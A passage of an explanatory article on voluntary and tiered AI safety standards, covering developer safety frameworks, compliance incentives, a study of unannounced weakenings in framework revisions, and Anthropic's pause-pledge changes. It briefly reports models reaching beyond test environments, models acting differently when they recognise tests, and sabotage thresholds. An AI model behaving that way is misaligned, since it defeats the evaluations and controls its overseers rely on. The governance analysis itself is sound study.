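# Tiered and non-binding standards in AI safety governance: do they change developer practice?

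## What non-binding and graded standards are

A non-binding standard, which lawyers also call soft law, is a published norm of conduct that no law requires a company to follow. In AI safety, the term covers companies' pledges to governments, codes of practice, technical standards, and the policies that developers write for themselves. Many of these texts are graded, meaning that they separate firm requirements from recommendations or set stricter safeguards for more dangerous models.

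Non-binding standards matter because developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) work mostly under rules that are voluntary or began that way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with input from over 100 experts, found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to turn some practices into legal duties. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of American rules, a California law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and a New York act takes effect in January 2027. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none has become law. The White House has preferred voluntary pledges. In September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed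 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Three of those six companies had already disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment, so it matters in practice whether unenforceable rules change what developers do. If they do, a good deal of protection is already in place, but if companies mostly produce documents, the public is less safe than the growing number of signatures suggests.

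### Two kinds of tier

The word "tier" has two meanings in this field, which people often confuse. An obligation tier is how strongly a standard binds: a minimum requirement ("must"), an expected practice ("should") or a recommendation ("may"). A risk tier is a level of dangerous capability in a model that calls for a matching set of safeguards.

A company is free to ignore a non-binding standard, but it cannot honestly claim to follow the standard if it skips a step marked "must." It can skip a "should" if it explains why, and it can skip a "may" without explanation.

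An invented rule shows how the two fit together. Suppose a standard on testing a model's hacking ability before release:

| What the test finds | Company's own staff run the test | Outside evaluator repeats it | Company publishes the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: no more help than a web search | must | may | may |
| Medium: helps a beginner carry out an attack | must | should | should |
| High: attacks well-defended systems unaided | must | must | should |

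The rows are risk tiers and the words in the cells are obligation tiers. A developer that skips the outside evaluator for a model in the middle row has departed from expected practice but has not broken the standard, whereas the same omission in the bottom row is a breach. A developer in a hurry can therefore do less either by finding a reason why the "should" does not apply this time or by judging that the model belongs one row higher in the table. The second is harder for an outsider to spot because it looks like a technical finding.

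Risk tiers vary widely between companies. In the 2025 safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI had two main levels. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needed safeguards. A "Critical" model could open unprecedented new routes, and OpenAI would halt further development until its safeguards met a stricter standard. Meta would not release a "High" model at all. Nvidia scored models from 1 to 5, and much of what changed with the score was who had to approve the risk assessment, up to an independent committee at level 5. Two models labelled "High" by different companies are therefore not necessarily equally dangerous, and the companies may respond differently. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) add in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that companies often don't explain basics such as why they set a threshold where they did, or how a test result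 translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

Risk tiers can also be legally binding. Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes five such tiers. The first four depend on how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree. A system high in none of them faces no requirements, while a system high in all three needs advance approval of its safety plan and a mathematical proof that it meets its specifications. The top tier bans any system that uses more than a set amount of computing power.

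### The main instruments

These texts come up most often in arguments about whether soft standards work. A signatory is a company that has publicly accepted a pledge or code.

| Instrument | Date | Issuer | Addressees | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Voluntary guidance |
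| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | US government, with the companies | Leading AI companies, seven at first | Voluntary pledge |
| Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting framework | October 2023; February 2025 | G7 governments; the OECD runs the reporting | Developers of advanced AI | Voluntary code, voluntary public reports |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Voluntary; auditors can certify conformity |
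| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | 16 developers at the launch | Voluntary pledge |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | Optional to sign; supports compliance with binding EU law |
| Company safety frameworks | From 2023 | Each developer | The developer itself | Company policy; some states now require one |
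| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | US president and six companies | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Voluntary pledge |

"Voluntary" covers quite different situations. A company may decline the EU code but must still comply with the law behind it. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes for AI as a whole, and risk management is only one component of that, as Ziosi and colleagues note. A certificate is therefore weak evidence about any particular model. A safety framework is a published policy in which a company sets its own rules for assessing and managing severe risks from its models.

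The table omits the safety pledges that seventeen Chinese companies made on their own in December 2024, through an industry alliance. Some voluntary schemes are also hard to classify because outsiders could not read them. In August 2026 the US administration had finished a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. On the day officials were to brief companies on it, the White House would not comment on whether it planned to release the text, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Unless the text is released, outsiders cannot check whether anyone follows the framework.

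### Four questions to put to the evidence

Signatures are easy to count. Bengio and colleagues report more than two dozen signatories to the EU code by December 2025, at least 20 developers with published reports under the G7 framework, and 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Those figures answer only the easiest of the questions that matter:

1. Did the company adopt the standard?
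2. Did it carry the standard out?
3. Did risk fall as a result of what it did?
4. Would it have done the same thing anyway?

A developer that signs up to the invented hacking standard has adopted it. Whether it has carried the standard out depends on what its staff did, such as whether they tested the model that went on sale early enough for a bad result to delay the launch. Researchers use the term "follow-through" for the extent to which a company does what it pledged, as far as outsiders can observe. That qualification matters a lot when most of the work happens out of public view.

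Developers can carry out their commitments well without reducing the risk. Models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them, so a team can run every required evaluation in good faith and still miss the capability it was looking for. A safeguard can also work well against the misuse its designers expected but fail to address the misuse that occurs. The effect on risk is the hardest part to measure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a lack of evidence on how far developers are meeting their voluntary commitments and on how far mitigations reduce risk in the real world.

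#### Decoupling

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for why organisations adopt policies without changing their practice. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, which includes schools and hospitals among its examples, they argued that an organisation takes on certain formal structures because society regards them as proper. The structures bring legitimacy, money and support, whether or not they help anyone do the work. They often clash with the work, but dropping them would cost the organisation its standing, and enforcing them to the letter would get in the way of the job. The organisation therefore keeps the structures and loosens their connection to daily activity. Managers leave goals vague, treat inspection as a ceremony and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Keeping a formal policy for outsiders to see while work goes on largely unaffected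 is called decoupling.

Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The people who write an AI company's safety framework may believe all of it, while the people who decide launch dates seldom read it. This makes decoupling hard to detect by asking the company, because the staff who answer are usually the ones who wrote the policy. Better evidence that the framework affects decisions would be a launch delayed because of a test result, or an official who had the authority to stop a release and used it.

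#### The selection effect

Even when firms follow a standard closely, that does not show that the standard caused their conduct. The selection effect is the error of crediting a standard with good conduct when the firms that joined were already behaving better, or joined because it was easy for them.

Comparing signatories to a code with other companies can overstate the code's effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that signatories get an outside evaluation for 80% of their releases and other companies for 30%, a gap of 50 percentage points. If the figures were 70% and 25% in the year before the code existed, signatories improved by 10 points and other companies by 5. The code would then account for about 5 points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. The comparison is even less reliable in frontier AI, because there are few frontier developers and most of them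 have signed something.

Voluntary standards are likely to draw on practices that companies already follow. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), compiled before the first AI Safety Summit, lists safety practices for developers to consider, including, by its own description, practices that some frontier companies were already following. The American framework for voluntary model reviews seems similar, since Semafor reported that people expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. When officials write down what leading companies do and then invite those companies to agree to it, high compliance is almost guaranteed.

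A standard that only writes down existing practice may still have an effect. A company that already tests its models might stop in a bad year, and a public promise could make stopping more awkward. The company's behavior should therefore be compared with what it would have done without the standard, which nobody can observe directly. Writing the practice down may also spread it to developers who were not following it before. Both effects are plausible, but the number of signatories is not evidence of either.

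### When compliance pays

A simple inequality helps to sort out the pressures on a company. It is an illustration and estimates nothing about any real firm. A firm complies with a standard when

*c* ≤ *b* + *pL*

where *c* is the cost of complying, *b* the benefit of complying, *p* the chance that somebody notices a breach, and *L* the firm's loss if they do.

Suppose the hacking test costs a developer $2 million in staff time and delayed sales, but running it brings in an extra $1 million from customers who care about safety. An outsider has a one-in-five chance of noticing a skipped test, and exposure would cost the firm $10 million. The expected benefit of running the test is then $1 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $3 million. This is more than the $2 million cost, so the firm runs the test.

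Now suppose the firm has four rivals with the same numbers, and each rival that skips the test reaches the market sooner and takes $1 million of the firm's sales. If one rival skips the test, *c* rises to $3 million, and testing is still just worthwhile for the firm. If two skip it, *c* rises to $4 million and the firm stops testing. All five firms are in the same position, so two outcomes are stable. Either all five test, at a cost of $2 million each, or none does, because testing alone would cost a firm $6 million. To make testing worthwhile for a firm even when all its rivals skip it, *p* would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.5, or *L* from $10 million to $25 million.

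The Future of Life Institute is pessimistic, arguing that companies are in a race to the bottom and have an incentive to abandon a voluntary commitment rather than lose to a competitor. The arithmetic partly supports this view, since good conduct can break down quickly once a few firms defect, and no single firm can restore it. But on these numbers the group can survive one defector, so how many companies join, and whether each believes the others mean it, can matter as much as how strict the text is.

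Two of the terms are easy to misread. *L* is the loss to the company, so if its model does a billion dollars' worth of damage to other people, that damage counts only to the extent that the company has to pay for it. *b* should include only what a firm gains by doing the work. Some rewards, such as favorable coverage or access to officials, come from signing alone, and a firm that signs and then skips the test keeps them until someone finds out. Where *p* is low, signing without testing can be the most profitable choice, which gives firms a motive for decoupling.

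The inequality also gives a rough idea of what obligation tiers do. Nobody can breach a "may", so *pL* is zero and firms follow it only when doing so is worthwhile in itself. Whether a firm has breached a "should" is open to argument, which tends to reduce *L*. A firm has little defence only when it breaches a clear "must".

### The case for soft standards, and the case against

The best argument for non-binding standards is probably speed. The six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits, but these do not begin until 2028. However, agreeing to a date does not guarantee an audit, and the signatories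 face no legal penalty for missing the deadline.

Supporters also point to flexibility. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that a law that identifies dangerous models by a technical feature, such as the computing power used to train them, may quickly go out of date, and that letting a regulator update the criteria may not solve the problem. The Future of Life Institute's top tier, with its fixed limits on computing power, is a rule of this kind. But Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep the law and aim it at large developers instead of particular models, which isn't the conclusion defenders of voluntary pledges usually want. Their argument is therefore much weaker against statutes in general than against statutes that Target models by technical features. Soft standards can also be slow to change. ISO reviews its standards every five years,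 and Ziosi and colleagues found that established risk management standards lag behind frontier AI while company frameworks adapt faster.

Another reason to start with a non-binding standard is to learn from it before legislating. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that the test would become a condition of entering the US market once it had proved effective. Hassabis expected companies to join for the prestige, since being tested would mark a developer as important (in effect, a *b* term). The Accord's signatories also allowed for later legislation, writing that it may make sense over time to codify its steps, according to the text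 quoted in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that other questions remained open.

Learning from non-binding standards before legislating requires someone to collect the results. Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models, and about which safeguards work. A trial period with no duty to report results could run for years and leave legislators knowing little more than when it began.

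Critics' most common complaint is that nothing happens to a company that breaks its word. This is slightly overstated, because *L* can include lost customers and damaged trust as well as fines, but those losses depend on someone noticing. The complaint that companies decide what the standards require of them seems harder to answer. The British government called its 2023 list a "menu", and companies were best placed to decide which items applied to them. Company frameworks leave even more to the developer, who chooses the risks, the thresholds and the response, so a company can comply fully with a framework that requires too little. Bengio and colleagues contrast these frameworks with risk management in aviation and nuclear power. They write that AI developers typically set no explicit numerical limit on acceptable risk, and that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision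 to accept a risk before release.

How much these objections matter depends on what would replace the pledges. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds that members of both American parties support bills for compulsory risk frameworks, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because different parties control the White House and Congress. If the alternative is no federal rule, a weak pledge is better than nothing, unless it gives legislators an excuse to wait. Binding rules are also unproven. Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to tell how the new transparency laws would affect company practice or risk.

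However, waiting could reduce compliance. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, argued in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is increasingly hard to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, *p* will tend to fall as models improve, and complying will no longer be in the interest of some companies that comply today.

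## How requirements and recommendations are worded and revised

The wording of a company's commitment affects whether anyone notices if the company breaks it. How tightly a commitment binds depends on its verb, its scope, what triggers it, who is responsible for it and what consequence follows.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) sorts the verbs in developers' safety frameworks into four ranks. The highest includes "must", "will" and "commit to", along with plain statements of what the company does. The second includes "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third "may", "could" and "consider", and the lowest "recommend" and "encourage".

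A strongly worded commitment can still require very little. In its 2026 framework, Microsoft promises that at least once a year "we will have an explicit discussion" about improving the document. Microsoft can keep this promise by holding one meeting a year, whatever the meeting decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains both stronger and weaker wording in a single table cell on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve on" its current protections, and then that "we expect to continuously meet" the standard it recommends to the industry, although "we cannot make guarantees". An outsider could hold Anthropic to having the protections, but not to their being effective.

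Comparing successive versions of a framework makes it easier to see what each part does. Zhu documents these changes:

| Part | Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | OpenAI | Will "continue to enable external research and government access" | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion |
| Scope | Meta | Models that match or exceed the frontier | Only models that exceed it |
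| Trigger | Google DeepMind | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Person responsible | Google DeepMind | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Consequence | Meta | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" |

Without the "2x", it is hard to show that a model has met DeepMind's trigger. DeepMind also changed the same sentence in a less obvious way. The earlier wording covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development in this way, while the later wording covers only a model that somebody has already used to do so. DeepMind described its definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement.

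### How complete the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve developers' frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. It uses 65 weighted criteria based on practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%. This can exceed every real score because different companies do best on different criteria. Suppose two criteria count equally, and one company scores 80% and 20% on them while another scores 10% and 60%. The companies average 50% and 35%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 70%. The 54% figure helps answer the claim that stricter commitments are unrealistic,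 because some developer has already written down each of them. It is weaker evidence that one company could carry them all out at once.

The gap between the median score and the score for the best practices combined was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices scored only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

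Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that writes that it may consider a pause has kept its word whether or not it pauses, so outsiders cannot predict what it will do or show afterwards that it broke a commitment. It is also often unclear who makes the final decision. The researchers acknowledge that vagueness may be sensible when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, but they conclude that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

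The scores are based on companies' documents, and the first limitation Stelling and colleagues list is that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. A company with a low score might test its models carefully but write little about it, while a company with a high score might ignore its own commitments. The researchers also graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Three of the six had helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria. A different group might have weighted the criteria differently, though it's hard to see how that would turn a median of 18% into a good score.

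A grade also goes out of date when the company changes the framework that was graded. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, less than three months after the old one scored 34%.

### How much companies disclose about their revisions

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how much a reader would learn about such changes from the company's own account of them. The study covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. Zhu collected 43 versions of their frameworks, including files that a company had replaced without changing the version number. Zhu also collected nine companion documents and every changelog, announcement or marked-up copy that explained a revision.

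Seven companies had published at least two numbered versions. Zhu traced twelve of their revisions, covering 710 commitments, in four steps:

1. Find each commitment in the older version and its counterpart in the newer one, then look for commitments with no predecessor.
2. Label each one retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document, or added. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, it counts as weakened.
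3. Keep only the material changes, meaning those that alter the scope, the trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, what the company will disclose, or the consequence.
4. Read the company's account of the revision, and nothing else, to see whether a reader would learn that this commitment changed in this direction.

If the reader would learn this, Zhu calls the change announced. If the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it, the change is partly announced. If the account doesn't mention it even that far, the change is silent. There are then two ways to calculate the share of silent revisions:

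strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ material changes

#### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

Anthropic's change from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was the largest revision in the study. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes Anthropic did not announce at all, is 31%.

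Anthropic announced the most important change, the loss of its pledge to pause, and explained it at length. It announced other changes only in part, including one to how often it would assess its models. Under version 2.2, a roughly fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency) was enough to trigger a full assessment. Anthropic said it would now publish risk reports every three to six months, but not that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. It did not announce some changes at all. For example, it stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without saying in the announcement where they had gone.

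The 67% rate counts all these changes equally, although most of the losses Anthropic failed to mention were smaller than the one it explained. The rate therefore does not mean that Anthropic obscured two-thirds of what mattered.

#### Results across companies

Four of the twelve revisions were xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them. The other eight compare as follows:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
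|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
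| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71%.

A long explanation of a revision can still be incomplete. Zhu counted more than 14,000 words and three itemised entries in Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0. DeepMind's explanation of version 3.1 had 358 words and six entries, and that revision had the lowest strict rate in the table. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate tended to fall as the number of entries rose, but eight is too few to be sure.

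A redline is a marked-up copy of the old text that shows every edit. Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) described two clarifications in the smaller update to version 3.1, which it said did not significantly change the policy's substance. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. All five were visible in the redline, but a reader who relied on the written summaries would have missed two. However, the redline does not separate material changes from corrections of style.

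Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, and counting them as strengthenings lowers the share to just under half. Neither figure is obviously the right one, because a new duty to publish a report adds something but may not make up for the loss of a duty to stop.

Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu argues that this fits decoupling, which gives a company reason to advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. On the lenient reading, however, the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Companies apparently mention both about equally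 often, but are less likely to make the direction of the change clear when it is a weakening. Zhu does not infer intent, since the staff who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about what is new.

Zhu also compared revisions before and after 1 January 2026, when California's law began to require large developers to justify material changes. The strict rate was 60% in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones, while the share of weakenings fell from 78% to 72%. This is far too little evidence to judge the law by. The mix of companies also differs between the two groups, and of the two companies in both, DeepMind's rate fell from 75% to 48% while Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%.

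#### How far to trust the numbers

The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of its author. One of Anthropic's Claude models first coded all 710 commitments, then Zhu reviewed 244 individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. The same model repeated the coding three times, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Claude models may share blind spots, and Anthropic is one of the companies studied.

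The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On that question, the two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on the same distinction.

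The lenient rate depends heavily on how specific a company's account has to be. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. When Zhu counted sections of a document instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. No comparable figure exists for safety standards in other industries, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually bad at this.

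### What happened to Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The pledge used the most binding kind of verb and applied to all future levels, and a pause would have been very expensive.

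Anthropic's general pledge to pause began to narrow in October 2024. Under version 2.0, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two named officers could approve stopgap measures. Zhu classes this as a silent weakening. In its changelog, Anthropic described the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Both descriptions have some merit. The pledge had become more specific and now included an alternative to stopping, but in version 2.2 Anthropic still promised to pause training a new model if, before ASL-3 security was ready, it became as capable as a model that needed it.

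Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) split the policy into the company's own plans, which it expected to carry out whatever others did, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
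| Helps expert teams make new ones | Apply the same protections to more uses; advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| Could sabotage work that people rely on | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automates or greatly speeds up research | Do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test alignment, publish reviewed reports | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

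Anthropic mostly committed to carrying out activities, while it recommended that the industry achieve specific outcomes. It can complete every item in the middle column without establishing that a model is safe enough to build. It expected to meet the recommended standard for basic weapons and for sabotage, but did not guarantee that it would.

Anthropic also kept several procedural duties. It must employ an officer responsible for the policy, publish risk reports every three to six months, give staff a way to report breaches, and protect them from retaliation. About once a year it must commission an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures, but the review does not have to assess the quality of the results. An external review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines roughly as one that could double the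 pace of AI progress, and omits important information from its published version.

An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

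There is a large gap between the conditions that trigger these two duties to delay. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of two rivals, one careful and one careless. Neither duty applies, because Anthropic has competitors and not all of them are safe. This situation looks normal for a competitive industry, and it is also where the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Because Anthropic itself judges the evidence about its rivals, outsiders would find it difficult to prove that either duty applied.

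Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it did not commit to pausing. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic kept the split between plans and recommendations but made the threshold for automated research more concrete. A model now crosses that threshold if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

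The definition already matters. In November 2026 Anthropic told the US securities regulator that readers should treat its threshold for accelerated AI progress as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a Gizmodo report.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let their rivals' conduct affect their own, but mainly by allowing weaker safeguards. According to Zhu's summary of the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable protection. OpenAI listed this change in its changelog. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework lets the company consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, when deciding whether to deploy a model.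 The previous version had no such provision.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's clause more easily than DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on a competitor's release, which is public, while DeepMind's depends on the company's own comparison of risks.

None of the Meta changes that Zhu quotes depends on competitors. In its 2026 framework, Meta replaced its ban on releasing models that test as high-risk with a weaker rule. It can now release such a model if it can reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and this condition applies even if its competitors are less careful.

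Anthropic's clauses can oblige it to improve or wait if a competitor is careful, but can also help it justify going ahead if a competitor is careless. If Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal risk argument in a risk report, its policy requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If it also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must discuss how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. These conditions make the argument harder to use but don't rule it out.

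Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. For example, three companies might have equally good safeguards, and each might reserve the right to match the weakest. If one drops a safeguard, the other two may drop it as well, even though they would have kept it if the first had. Each can then correctly say that its model adds little to the existing risk. An absolute limit on risk would avoid this problem, but a company that kept to such a limit could fall behind its competitors while the risk to the public stayed high.

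### Why companies loosen their commitments

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. One was that telling when a model had crossed a threshold proved much harder than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

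Anthropic also argued that no company could meet some of the terms alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, according to which the highest standard of security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels in a way that made compliance easy, but wrote that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. If those were the alternatives, withdrawing the promise openly was better than weakening it through easy definitions.

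Anthropic's remaining argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious objection to a long, unconditional pause, but a much weaker reason for dropping a list of worrying capabilities, which would take little effort to maintain and would not slow anyone down.

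Critics reply that companies loosen commitments just as those commitments begin to constrain them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a charge by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that version 3.0 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when a company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly steps the company had taken, including strictly filtering biological content and delaying the release of a model called Mythos.

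The timing gives the critics some support. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also said that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

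But a company that was honestly learning might produce a similar record, because people discover what is wrong with a rule when they have to apply it. The better test is whether the company tightens rules as readily as it relaxes them, and whether it is equally frank about both. With the reservations already given, Zhu's figures are evidence that the companies are not equally frank. They are less clear on whether the companies relax rules more readily, because the companies also made many new commitments. Anthropic did carry out ASL-3, and it says that the need to comply led it to develop better filters for dangerous content. That is a real change in practice, even if the company is reporting on itself.

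Softer promises can also lead to work. Alongside version 3.0, Anthropic published a roadmap of goals that were explicitly not "hard commitments". One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match everything outside researchers had found through its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. This is modest evidence, because Anthropic chose the goal, thought it had a moderate chance of success and graded the result itself. However, meeting the goal required more than publishing another document.

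The episode that best fits neither side came in November 2026, when Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though it had made no general pledge to pause. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. If Anthropic can delay training that long on its own, it could presumably promise some delay in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei himself wrote that control over a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and so far the decision to delay has depended on Anthropic's willingness.

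## What happens when a model crosses a company's own threshold

A threshold in a safety framework is a company's promise to add safeguards or stop if a model becomes able to cause a certain kind of harm. At first these promises required little of developers, because their models fell well short of the thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* stated that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. A month later Anthropic acted on one of its own thresholds for the first time, and in September 2026 OpenAI declared that a model had reached the top level of the company's scale.

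### Who decides at each step

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Every frontier model it plans to release goes through the same steps.

| Step | Who decides | Where discretion enters |
|---|---|---|
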